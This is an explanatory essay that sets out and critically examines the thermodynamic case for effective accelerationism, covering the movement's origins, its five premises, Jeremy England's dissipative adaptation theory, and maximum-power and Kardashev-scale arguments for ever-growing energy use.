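# The thermodynamic argument for effective accelerationism

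## What the argument says and who makes it

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as they can. Many of its supporters simply like free markets and dislike regulation, and they don't need a theory for that. The founders also argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour life, intelligence and growing civilizations, so that whoever speeds up technology is going along with a direction the physical world already has.

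### Origins

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos (a play on the name of Amazon's founder) announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a May 2022 tweet that he later admitted was partly a joke. That month four pseudonymous authors (Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) published a first newsletter. The movement's early writing drew on thermodynamics. The e/acc manifesto that Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising* appeals to the second law and describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". It adds that the engine of "technocapital" cannot stop and that "going back is not an option".

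Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the main text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (the Notes), on 10 July 2022. It is a few pages of bullet points, subtitled "A physics-first view". Jezos recalled in 2026 that he wrote it in his last two weeks of holiday before starting a company. It went viral, and well-known investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their profiles.

*Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google. Its reporters had compared recordings of Verdon's talks with Jezos's voice in online audio chats. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs computer chips that use random thermal fluctuations instead of suppressing them, aiming to run AI on far less energy. Later that month, Verdon told the podcaster Lex Fridman that seeing the world through thermodynamics had helped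 with both the philosophy and the engineering (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He therefore has a commercial stake in people finding this physics important, and he is open about it.

The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, an older movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Effective accelerationism also draws on the older accelerationism of the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism as a self-driving force that remakes society and will eventually outgrow its human makers. A footnote in the Notes credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon still held this view in June 2026, when he called himself "Landian" in this sense in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast *Manifold*.

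### The physics the argument uses

A pan of soup on a stove is enough to explain the terms.

A hot pan in a cool kitchen, with the burner off, cools and never reheats itself. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we observe of a system. The same energy can be arranged among molecules in vastly more ways when it is spread through the kitchen than when it is concentrated in the pan, so the spread-out state has higher entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not, on average, decrease.

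Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. While the soup is hotter than the air, a small engine could run on the difference. Once soup and air reach the same temperature the kitchen holds as much energy as before, and none of it will turn a wheel. For a system held at a constant temperature and volume, physicists write

F = U − TS,

where F is free energy, U total energy, T temperature and S entropy. (Verdon's spoken version, "energy minus entropy", leaves out the temperature.) Dissipation is the turning of free energy into heat. When an amount W of free energy becomes heat in surroundings at temperature T, entropy rises by W/T. A person at rest, burning food at about 100 watts in a room at 300 kelvin, adds about a third of a joule per kelvin every second.

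When a thin layer of soup is heated over a very low flame, the liquid stays still and heat moves up through it. Past a certain threshold, hot soup starts rising in some places and cooler soup sinking in others, forming a regular pattern of cells that lasts as long as the flame does. The chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, used the term "dissipative structures" for ordered patterns that exist only while energy flows through them. Erwin Schrödinger had made a similar point about organisms in *What Is Life?* (1944). An animal keeps its own entropy low by eating well-ordered matter and giving off heat and waste, but the total entropy of the animal and its surroundings still goes up.

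Life is compatible with the second law and needs a supply of free energy, which is textbook material. E/acc also claims that physics actively produces such structures because they dissipate energy, and that this tendency is stronger the more they dissipate. The soup example makes this look plausible, since rolling cells carry heat upward faster than still liquid would. Verdon told Fridman that "life is a sort of fire that seeks out free energy".

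### The five premises

The founders never set their case out as a formal argument. It falls into five premises and a conclusion:

- P1: Driven matter, meaning matter with energy flowing through it from outside, tends towards forms that capture more free energy and dissipate it.
- P2: Life, intelligence, firms and markets are cases of this tendency.
- P3: Futures with larger and smarter civilizations are therefore exponentially more likely than others.
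- P4: We should go along with the tendency, and captured free energy is the measure of progress.
- P5: Free markets and fast technological change serve the tendency, while central control hinders it.
- Conclusion: We should accelerate technology, and AI most of all.

P1 to P3 are claims about what happens, P4 is a claim about what is good, and P5 is a claim about which institutions work.

For P1, Verdon and bayeslord cite the physicist Jeremy England, whose hypothesis of dissipative adaptation describes how matter under an energy flow can come to look adapted to that flow. They conclude in the Notes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has learned to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy. Verdon means "exponentially" literally, because the dissipated heat appears in an exponent in the equations he has in mind, so a modest difference in heat makes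 an enormous difference in the odds. This gives the argument its force, since an exponential tendency towards growth, unlike a slight one, would outweigh almost anything people decided to do about it.

P2 extends the tendency to life, intelligence and economies. More copies of an organism burn more free energy, so evolution by natural selection becomes a special case of P1. Intelligence has the same effect on a shorter timescale, because an animal that can spot patterns finds food within its own lifetime, without waiting for its descendants to evolve a better sense of smell. At a larger scale are what Verdon and bayeslord call "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Money flows to the ones that are useful to the larger whole, without a planner directing it. A market economy thus searches its surroundings for opportunities and reorganizes itself to use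 them, roughly as a brain does, and in this sense they call capitalism a form of intelligence.

The argument is right that firms run on free energy and that prices carry information no single person has. But the quantity being captured changes as the argument moves from matter to markets. Matter captures energy, while the Notes describe markets as capturing "utility/energy", which combines two different things. Markets reward whatever people will pay for, and a software firm can earn far more per joule than an aluminium smelter. To support P2, the founders need a reason to think that selection for profit is, in the long run, selection for energy capture. The closest they come is observing that growth of any kind takes energy.

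P3 follows if P1 and P2 hold. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, combines the first three premises into the idea that a simple and powerful principle of non-equilibrium thermodynamics favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, with countries and markets counted as life-like. Verdon presents this as a tendency, not a guarantee. He told Fridman that by the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically, and we can make it so". He also thinks that optimism helps bring about a better future and pessimism a worse one, which is why he set out to build a movement rather than leave the outcome to thermodynamics.

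"Grander" does not imply "better", though, so Verdon and bayeslord need a further claim. They expect minds to move onto machines, and the Notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A reader might worry that the winners of this process would be intelligent but not conscious, leaving no one to enjoy the larger civilization. Verdon and bayeslord reply that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones, because consciousness arises naturally once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. They do not derive this claim, and it does not follow from P1, which concerns energy and heat. Someone who accepts all the physics but doubts this claim could expect a very large civilization with nothing of value in it.

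At P4 the argument turns from description to advice. The Notes say that e/acc "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'". The inner quotation marks are in the original, so the founders need not believe that the universe literally wants anything. Verdon made the best case for P4 later, in the conversation with Hsu, when he argued against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He argued that pain signals that you may be about to die, and heartbreak signals that you are less likely to pass on your genes or ideas. On this view, feelings are the body's biased and noisy estimate of its chances of persisting. Maximizing that estimate directly leads to slot machines, endless short videos and people who stimulate their own pleasure centres all day. He said it would be wiser to aim at persistence itself, and to track it by captured free energy, which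 physicists can measure.

This has some appeal, since most people do recoil from a future of blissful addicts, and a measurable goal is harder to fudge than a vague one. Verdon compared those who find the view too cold towards human beings to those who scolded Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of things. However, the argument is only a partial reply to effective altruism, because not all effective altruists are hedonic utilitarians. Verdon said he did not know whether they all were. Many care about people's preferences, or about rights, or about several things at once, and an argument against maximizing pleasure does not refute those views.

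P5 has the most detailed support of the five. The Notes contain several separate arguments for it:

- Variety feeds adaptation. A theorem of the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher ties the speed at which a population's fitness improves to the variation within it, and regulators tend to reduce variation because that makes a society easier to steer.
- Planners work from models too simple for the economy they are trying to control, and their information is poor by the time it has climbed the hierarchy.
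- Perfect surveillance would not rescue them, because no model that a human being can understand would capture so chaotic a system.
- Central control has a single point of failure. Whoever corrupts the top corrupts everything below it.

Verdon also gave Hsu a comparison from computer science. A program that only exploits what it already knows, and never explores, gets stuck on mediocre answers, while a market explores many options at once. He called a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest the greatest danger, since whoever held the lead could predict and dominate everybody else. For that reason he favours open-source AI and wants people to own their own machines.

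Hsu objected on behalf of people who fear AI that they would accept as much variety as possible, so long as the chance of things going very badly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this trade is impossible because disruptive inventions come from the same rare, unpredictable events as the disasters, so preventing those events would prevent the inventions too. Whether he is right depends on how far the good and bad extremes share a source. Regulators have made aeroplanes much safer without stopping the development of new ones, so it is at least sometimes possible to reduce the danger and keep the inventions, and Verdon would need to show that AI is different. He has softened a little on regulation in general. He once wanted no central control, but now thinks some balance is needed, with a central authority setting one or two broad numbers, as the US Federal Reserve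 sets an interest rate. He still thinks that having no AI regulation is best for now.

P5 is the only one of the five premises that needs no physics to support it, which probably explains much of the movement's reach. The New Atlantis found that many of the technologists drawn to e/acc did not work on AI and were reacting to a decade of public hostility towards their industry. The founders also do not reject every kind of safety work. One of them, bayeslord, has called efforts to make AI reliable valuable, while wanting "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

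### How the case has changed since 2022

Verdon's policy has stayed much the same over four years, but his claims about what physics favours and what we should maximize have changed.

In 2022, Verdon and bayeslord favoured dissipation. The Notes describe having more beings that turn free energy into entropy faster as "'more optimal', thermodynamically speaking". But the wording is inconsistent. Much further down the list, where Verdon and bayeslord discuss the "will of the universe", civilizations convert free energy into "utility" instead of entropy. The change matters because a forest fire produces plenty of entropy, and hardly anyone would call it progress.

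By the end of 2023 Verdon was describing the goal as climbing the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed this ranking in 1964 as an aid to thinking about alien civilizations that radio telescopes might detect. Type I uses power on the scale of a planet, type II on that of a star and type III on that of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three steps into a continuous scale:

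K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

with P the power a civilization uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is about 13.3; take away 6 and divide by 10, and K comes to about 0.73. Type I sits at 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times our present use, type II at 10²⁶ and type III at 10³⁶. Because the scale is logarithmic, a doubling of power adds only 0.03, wherever a civilization starts from.

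Hsu illustrated success on this measure with aliens who visit the solar system and are impressed to find its inhabitants capturing half the energy of their sun. Verdon agreed that this fairly described e/acc's goal. Half the sun's output is about 1.9 × 10²⁶ watts, or K ≈ 2.03.

The scale improves on entropy by counting only energy that a civilization uses, which excludes the forest fire. But it ignores what the energy is for and how well it is used, which is awkward for Verdon because his company, Extropic, aims to get more computation out of each watt. If its chips let the world do the same computation with less power, K would fall. Verdon's answer is to multiply total watts by intelligence per watt to get total intelligence, which he called "the ultimate good". This is sensible, but it departs from P4 by making intelligence the goal and captured energy only one of its two factors.

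The latest version, which Verdon described to Hsu, starts from the claim that every system tries to keep existing. To do so, it must predict its surroundings, so it becomes more intelligent as they become more complex, and it captures free energy to power itself. Verdon draws here on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes living things as minimizing variational free energy. That is a statistical quantity, roughly a bound on how surprising their inputs are, and not a store of energy. Verdon claims that persisting in this sense is "correlated with" capturing free energy in the ordinary sense. He said he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and hoped to put the framework into peer-reviewed papers, which had not appeared by June 2026.

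Persistence is an easier goal to defend than entropy, because nearly everyone wants civilization to last. But it can conflict with the older goals. A camping stove on full flame, for example, dissipates energy fastest but runs out of gas soonest. Verdon also described to Hsu a trade-off that any lasting thing faces. If it stays the same while the world changes, it dies out, but if it changes very quickly, it loses the information that made it what it was. His slogan, "accelerate or die", addresses only the first risk. The full trade-off suggests that there is some best speed of change, which may be faster or slower than the present one. Concluding that change should be "as fast as possible" would require a further argument about where that speed lies.

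## What Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation shows

Verdon and bayeslord credit Jeremy England with premise P1, the claim that driven matter tends towards forms that capture and dissipate more free energy. England developed the theory of dissipative adaptation as a physicist at MIT. His work combines sound, exact mathematics with a hypothesis about how complicated systems usually behave, and P1 depends on that hypothesis.

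### Why a billiard shot never rewinds

Film a billiard ball rolling across a table without friction, and the film looks just as plausible when played backwards. On a real table, friction turns the ball's motion into heat in the cloth. For the backward film to come true, the jiggling molecules of the cloth would all have to push the ball in the same direction at the right moments and hand the heat back as motion. Newton's laws allow this, but it is fantastically unlikely. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks showed exactly how unlikely:

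P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy produced in the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, the exponent is Q/kT.

The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates the relation with a billiard shot. A 170-gram ball moving at 2 metres per second carries 0.34 joules. Dividing that by kT, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, gives an exponent of about 8 × 10¹⁹. The shot is therefore more probable than its reverse by a factor with some 36 billion billion digits.

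Crooks's relation holds even when an outside force pushes the system hard, as long as the force's changes also happen in reverse order in the reversed process. Many older results work only near equilibrium, the settled state in which no energy flows, but living things are far from it. The exponential in e/acc's argument also comes from Crooks's relation.

However, the relation compares a process only with its own reverse. It implies that a hard shot is exponentially less likely than a soft one to run in reverse, but it does not give the odds that a player will hit hard rather than softly. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same point about England's theory: a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

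### The heat of a dividing bacterium

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the relation from exact molecular paths to states that an observer can recognize, such as "one bacterium in the broth" and "two bacteria in the broth". For a change from the first state to the second,

Q/T + ΔS(internal) ≥ k ln [P(forward) / P(reverse)],

where Q is the average heat released and ΔS(internal) is the change in the entropy of the broth and bacteria. The harder a change is to undo, the more entropy it must produce at a minimum.

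To apply this to *E. coli*, England needed the probability that one of two bacteria would revert to food within a single division time of 20 minutes, leaving one cell. This is too unlikely ever to be observed, so he used chemistry to estimate an upper limit. A bacterium contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which hold its proteins together, and a single bond in water takes about 600 years to break on its own. Reverting to nutrients must be less likely than all of the cell's peptide bonds breaking. England also had to account for the surviving cell, which would keep growing. He reasoned that the most likely way to return to one cell was for the survivor to divide a little early and for one of its daughters to disintegrate too.

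These estimates give a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per peptide bond. The real cell releases about 220 kT per bond, a little over five times the minimum. In total, it releases about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division.

This calculation gives P1 less support than it may seem to, because it sets a minimum for the heat a bacterium must release but doesn't show that anything drives the heat above that minimum. England found it remarkable that the cell releases so little heat for what it does. He also noted that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same amount of heat, and that the speed of its chemical machinery probably limits its growth.

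The same paper has a formula for growing populations that comes closer to P1. If each replicator makes copies at rate g and falls apart at rate δ, the entropy produced per copy must be at least k ln(g/δ). With durability and internal entropy held fixed, a replicator that dissipates more heat can grow faster. But being less durable also raises its potential growth rate, so the formula is no more a reason to use more energy than to build less durable things. England's example was an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and whose bonds last about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. The same reaction in DNA, whose bonds last some 30 million years, would need to release at least 16, more than the reaction can supply.

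*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) disputes the formula, arguing that no bound of this kind can apply to self-replicating systems. The exact reverse of a replicator copying itself is two replicators merging into one. When a single replicator falls apart into its ingredients, it reverses a different reaction, in which a replicator forms without a parent. So g and δ belong to different reactions, and Crooks's relation only relates a reaction to its own reverse. If this argument is right, the formula gives no thermodynamic reason to expect replicators that dissipate more to grow faster.

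England's general inequality, which he applied to the bacterium, is better supported. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the relation behind it by treating molecular motion as deterministic instead of random. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, concluded that it rests on "serious physical ideas".

### What decides between two outcomes

P1 needs a comparison between different futures, and Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, provided one. They consider a large collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings that stay at one temperature. An outside force, called the drive, does work on the particles, as sunlight does on a leaf. The particles start in a given state, and after a fixed time they may have reached outcome A or outcome B. Applying Crooks's relation to each outcome and dividing one result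 by the other gives, for two outcomes that cover equally many microscopic arrangements,

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = −(E_A − E_B)/kT + ln(R_A/R_B) + (W_A − W_B)/kT − (Φ_A − Φ_B).

E is the energy of each outcome. Other things being equal, the lower-energy outcome is more likely. If there is no drive and the system has a very long time to settle, the energy term is the only one left, and the formula reduces to ordinary equilibrium physics.

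R is the probability that the system returns from the outcome to its starting state in the same amount of time, with the drive and all motions reversed. An outcome is more likely if it is easier to reverse, because a barrier between two states slows transitions in both directions.

W is the average work the system absorbs from the drive on its way to the outcome. When A and B have equal energy, any extra work absorbed on the way to A has ended up as heat in the surroundings. W is the term behind dissipative adaptation. Suppose a particle sits in a dent, and its ordinary jiggling is too weak to carry it over the ridge into the next one. A kick from the drive takes it over, and the kick's energy then disperses as heat, so the particle lacks the energy to return. As such changes accumulate, the system's state comes to reflect the times when it absorbed energy well.

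Φ corrects for fluctuations in that work. If the work follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then Φ = σ²/2(kT)². Reliable absorption therefore counts for more than the same average produced by a few runs with unusually high absorption.

The terms can oppose each other. In a small example of this, the starting state and both outcomes have the same energy, and the work is the same on every run, so the first and last terms vanish.

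| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Work absorbed on the way | 30 kT | 10 kT |
| Probability of reversal (R) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Resulting probability of the outcome | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The work term favours A by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one. But A lies behind a much higher barrier, and its reversal is a trillion times less likely than B's, which contributes ln(10⁻¹²) = −27.6. The total is −7.6, so B is about 2,000 times more likely than A, although A dissipates three times as much. If the work on the way to A also varied with a standard deviation of 5 kT, Φ would subtract another 12.5, and the odds in favour of B would rise to about 550 million to one.

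If the reversal probabilities were equal, A would be much more likely, so the case for P1 depends on whether the competing outcomes are about equally easy to reach. In the 2014 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England argued that a large system has an enormous variety of possible arrangements, and that even among those of equal size and equally easy to reach, the work the system absorbs on the way should vary widely. Within such a group, the arrangements that involve absorbing more work are more likely. That is plausible, but it applies only to arrangements that are equally easy to reach, and nothing guarantees that this is true of a forest and a bare rock, or of a growing civilization and a ruined one.

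Usually, no one can check this either. By the preprint's own account, calculating the reversal probabilities requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, at which point "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation".

### Simulations and experiments

England's group has simulated much simpler systems than a forest. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, a 2017 paper by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England, describes a toy chemistry in which particles move at random and react while a force pushes them back and forth at a fixed frequency. Structures emerged that resonated with the force, as a child's swing does when someone pushes it at the right moments. Their stability depended on the extra work they absorbed.

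In the same year, Jordan Horowitz and England simulated chemical mixtures with reactions linked at random, in which only rare combinations of concentrations could draw strongly on an outside energy source. The mixtures tended to end up in rare, finely tuned states where the source's influence was extreme.

There is also some laboratory evidence. Dilip Kondepudi and colleagues placed 40 metal beads in oil under a strong voltage. The beads started in a random arrangement and tended to gather into tree-like patterns that carried current more easily and dissipated energy faster.

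So the mechanism behind P1 is real, at least in systems with good absorbers within reach. But England warned against generalizing from it in 2015, in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. He warned that rare paths with unusually little dissipation can dominate the averages in the formula. He also made a point that is more damaging for e/acc, which is that a system that absorbed a lot of work in the past may not be able to absorb a lot now. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's voice takes in energy until it breaks, and the fragments no longer resonate, so England wrote that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

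For this reason he said that we cannot assume dissipation rates always rise. Close to equilibrium, the theory even agrees with Prigogine's older result that a system settles into the steady state that produces entropy most slowly. W in the formula is the work absorbed along the way, whereas P1 concerns forms that keep capturing energy after they arise. A tendency to absorb work along the way therefore supports e/acc's argument only if the resulting forms also keep capturing energy.

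England's later work moved further from the idea that high dissipation matters most. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues published a principle in *Science* based on "rattling", a measure of how randomly a system moves in response to its drive. They tested it on small robots that flapped their arms inside a ring and pushed one another around. The robots spent most of their time in orderly, repeating movements with low rattling. Systems leave high-rattling arrangements quickly because their motion there is more random, and they stay longer in low-rattling ones. An arrangement can have low rattling because it absorbs little energy or because it absorbs a lot in a regular way, so low rattling does not imply high energy capture.

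### Dissipation and the working of living things

P2 extends the tendency to life, which raises the question of whether living machinery works better when it dissipates more. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) argued that this is not generally true and gave three models as counterexamples.

Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along tracks inside cells, uses the molecule ATP as fuel. As the ATP concentration rises from 1 to 10 millimolar, kinesin dissipates more energy, but its efficiency peaks at about 3.5 millimolar and then falls. In a chemical model of the body's daily clock, the cycles were most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In a model of how a sensor adjusts to a lasting stimulus, extra dissipation did not reliably make the adjustment more accurate.

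Baiesi and Maes traced this to a general feature of driven systems. The rate of any jump between two states depends on two factors. One is tied to the entropy the jump produces and determines how much faster the forward jump is than the backward one. The other speeds up or slows down both directions equally, and dissipation does not determine it. A system's behaviour far from equilibrium depends on both factors.

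They illustrated the difference with a walker that a force pushes to the right along a line full of obstacles. In suitable units, the force is E and the obstacles multiply the rate of steps in both directions by e^(−E/2)/E, so a stronger force gets the walker more badly stuck. Its average speed is then (1 − e^(−E))/E, and its rate of entropy production is 1 − e^(−E). Raising the force from 1 to 10 increases entropy production by 58% but cuts the speed by 84%, so a rise in entropy production doesn't show that the walker is moving faster.

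Dissipation may still be useful to living things. Baiesi and Maes chose models to disprove a universal rule, and more dissipation may well improve performance in other systems. But the founders of e/acc need a universal tendency, since they want to extend it from molecules to markets.

### How the Notes use the theory

Verdon and bayeslord write in the Notes that dissipative adaptation is "derived from the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". There is no theorem of that name. It runs together three results:

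- Jarzynski's equality, which Chris Jarzynski published in 1997, gives the difference in free energy between two states from repeated measurements of the work it takes to drive a system from one towards the other, however fast.
- Crooks's fluctuation theorem of 1999 compares a process with its reverse.
- The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is decades older. It applies near equilibrium, and links a system's response to a gentle push with its random fluctuations when left alone.

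*On the Fluctuations of Dissipation* (Crooks, 2025) lists the first two as separate results, and MIT's lecture *Fluctuation-dissipation relations & fluctuation theorems* treats the third separately. The three are closely related, and Jarzynski's equality follows from Crooks's theorem. Using the wrong name does not by itself weaken the argument.

More seriously, the Notes present dissipative adaptation as the established explanation for the origin of life, although England proposed it as a hypothesis. They also describe matter as reconfiguring itself to extract "energy and utility" in order to preserve and replicate itself. England's formula has terms for energy, work and probabilities of reversal, but none for utility, and it favours a structure's survival only when the other terms allow.

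The exponential in Crooks's relation compares the probability of a process only with that of its own reversal. To support the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" some futures over others, Verdon and bayeslord would have to show that the reversal and fluctuation terms do not cancel the advantage of greater dissipation. The Notes mention neither term. The growth of a large civilization would produce a great deal of entropy and would be practically impossible to reverse, but the same is true of its collapse.

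## Whether physics favours civilizations that use ever more energy

P2 and P3 may have other support, although England's formula does not establish which of two futures is likelier. For about a century, some scientists have argued that competition selects whatever uses the most energy, whether the competitors are bacteria, forests or economies.

### Selection for power

The chemist and statistician Alfred Lotka argued in two 1922 papers that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more energy, as long as unused energy is within reach. If two kinds of plant share a field where some sunlight still falls on bare ground, the kind that catches more of that light can make more seeds. In time it fills the field, and more energy flows through living things than before. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton later developed Lotka's idea into the maximum power principle and also applied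 it to human economies, as Hall and McWhirter recount in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023).

This supports P2 better than England's work does, because the mechanism can carry over from organisms to societies. A country with more energy can build more factories and weapons than its neighbours, who must then copy it or fall behind. Some long-run patterns also fit. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* (2025), an essay on entropy and sustainability, lists several theories of rising energy flow, including one by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who ranks things by the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram. The rate for a resting person is about 1.4 watts per kilogram, more than 7,000 times the Sun's.

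But Lotka's argument works only where competitors are short of energy. In a desert, a plant that saves water can outlive one that catches more light. Firms are usually short of customers or skilled staff, and a firm that cuts its power bill can undersell a rival that doesn't. Hall and McWhirter acknowledge "considerable confusion" in how people understand and apply the principle.

Lotka was also writing about energy flow, and *The Entropy of Entropy* points out that his papers tend to ignore the production of entropy. The principle of maximum entropy production makes a further claim, that a system with energy flowing through it settles into the state that produces entropy fastest, given its constraints. Its best-known success is in climate science. Heat flowing at a rate Q from a warm region to a cold one produces entropy at the rate

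Q (1/T_cold − 1/T_warm).

Q would be zero if winds and currents carried no heat from the tropics to the poles, and the bracket would be zero if they carried enough to even out the temperatures. The maximum lies in between. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge found that the temperatures at this maximum roughly match the Earth's real ones, and later researchers made similar calculations for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan.

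Physicists still dispute why the maximum entropy production principle should hold at all. Near equilibrium, Prigogine's result is that steady states minimize entropy production instead. According to *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026), no general principle of this kind exists far from equilibrium, and the proposed derivations have not withstood scrutiny.

The answer can also depend on how the energy arrives. In the earlier example, a layer of soup starts to roll when heated from below. If the stove holds the bottom of the pan at a fixed temperature, the rolling cells carry more heat, so Q rises and the soup produces entropy faster. If the stove instead supplies a fixed amount of heat per second, Q cannot rise. The cells only cool the bottom of the pan, which shrinks the bracket, so the soup produces entropy more slowly than it would if it lay still.

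### From silver flakes to the Kardashev scale

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, go furthest in connecting this principle to civilizations. They suspended silver particles in vials of alcohol, put two electrodes into each vial, and applied a voltage through a fixed resistor. The electric field linked the particles into a chain between the electrodes. The vial's resistance then fell sharply and the current rose. In the single-vial runs with silver flakes, the current reached an average of 97% of the maximum the circuit allowed.

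Han and colleagues then connected two vials side by side, so that both had the same voltage across them. In 14 of 15 runs, only one vial ended up carrying a substantial current. The first chain to form lowered the voltage across both vials, leaving too little for a second chain to form. At 300 volts, the highest setting, chains formed in both vials. They see this as a physical form of natural selection, in which the structure that dissipates the most energy takes away the energy that competing structures need.

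The competition is real, but it is weak evidence for a general law. The circuit's total heat is voltage times current, and the supply fixes the voltage, so producing the most entropy just means having the least resistance. Ordinary electrical forces explain why the particles link up. If the supply held the current constant instead, the same chain would reduce the total heat. Some samples never formed a chain because the particles sank to the bottom first.

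The circuit also shows that maximum power and maximum entropy production are different. With 80 volts and a resistor of 500,000 ohms, the heat output inside the vial peaks at 3.2 milliwatts, when the vial's resistance equals the resistor's. The chain often keeps improving past that point. When the current reaches 98% of its maximum, the vial releases only about 0.25 milliwatts and the resistor about 12.3 milliwatts. Han and colleagues compare this to human history, in which most of the heat we cause now comes from machines and power stations rather than our bodies.

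By analogy, they propose that maximum entropy production also drives civilizations up the Kardashev scale, and they call the climb "not optional or cultural". They get their growth rate of 1.5% a year by fitting an exponential to about two centuries of human energy use, rather than deriving it from the principle. Extended forward, the curve reaches the power of the sunlight arriving at Earth in about 2600, the Sun's total output in about 4100 and the galaxy's in about 5600. Their written forecast differs from the curve, putting type I within 200 to 500 years and type II 3,000 to 10,000 years after that.

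The principle can also become circular, which Han and colleagues identify as a deeper problem. If a system produces less entropy than expected, a defender can always say that some constraint held it back. Han and colleagues' circuit avoids this because anyone can calculate its maximum before the experiment. Nobody can do that for a civilization, especially if, as they suggest, its constraints loosen as it spreads to other planets and stars.

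The historical record doesn't establish exponential growth either. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to world energy use from 1965 to 2024, when it rose from about 5 to 20 trillion watts. The line rises by 0.24 trillion watts a year and the exponential by 2% a year. Each explained 98.7% of the variation, and neither fitted clearly better in a formal comparison. If extended, the exponential reaches the Sun's output in about the year 3500, while the straight line takes 1.6 million billion years, far longer than the Sun will last.

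Gurovich rejects the 1% growth rate that Kardashev assumed in 1964, but only because actual growth was faster. Sixty years of one civilization's history is a small sample, and it contains less information than sixty independent measurements would, because each year resembles the one before. Even clearly exponential growth would not show that thermodynamics caused it, because population growth and cheap fossil fuel could produce the same curve.

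Exponential growth in energy use on Earth would in any case reach a limit within centuries. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or one 6,000th as much. At 2% growth a year, our energy use would match the absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, Earth would then have to shed twice as much heat as now, which would warm it by roughly 50 °C. Further growth would have to happen in space. That may be possible, but whether people manage it depends on engineering, cost and what they want, none of which the second law determines.

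### A tree, two planets and the universe

In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a December 2023 LessWrong post, the user dr_s asks whether England's theory can predict life at three scales.

The smallest example is a single tree on dark soil. Its leaves turn some sunlight into sugar and the rest into heat, and the tree later burns the sugar, releasing that energy as heat too. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil directly. Nearly all of it ends up as heat either way, so the tree's ability to capture energy gives it little or no advantage in total dissipation. A commenter replied that a tree does dissipate more than bare ground. That is sometimes true, since a forest reflects less light than pale sand, but lifeless dark rock also reflects little light.

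The same reasoning applies to a whole planet. Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit, but it has only about a seventh of Earth's surface area, so it turns about as much sunlight into heat in total. Because Mercury is hotter, each joule it radiates carries away less entropy, but the two planets still produce entropy at broadly similar rates. Earth is full of life and Mercury, as far as anyone knows, has none, so total dissipation is a poor guide to whether a planet has life. That depends on chemistry, which enters England's formula through terms that nobody can calculate.

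The theory does not apply to the universe as a whole, because England's result requires an outside drive and the universe has none that anyone knows of. Izaurieta and colleagues add that the theory fails even for one collapsing gas cloud, because there is no suitable heat bath and the cloud cannot fluctuate back and forth between becoming stars and becoming a black hole. Gravity also violates the theory's assumption that doubling a system's size doubles quantities such as its energy.

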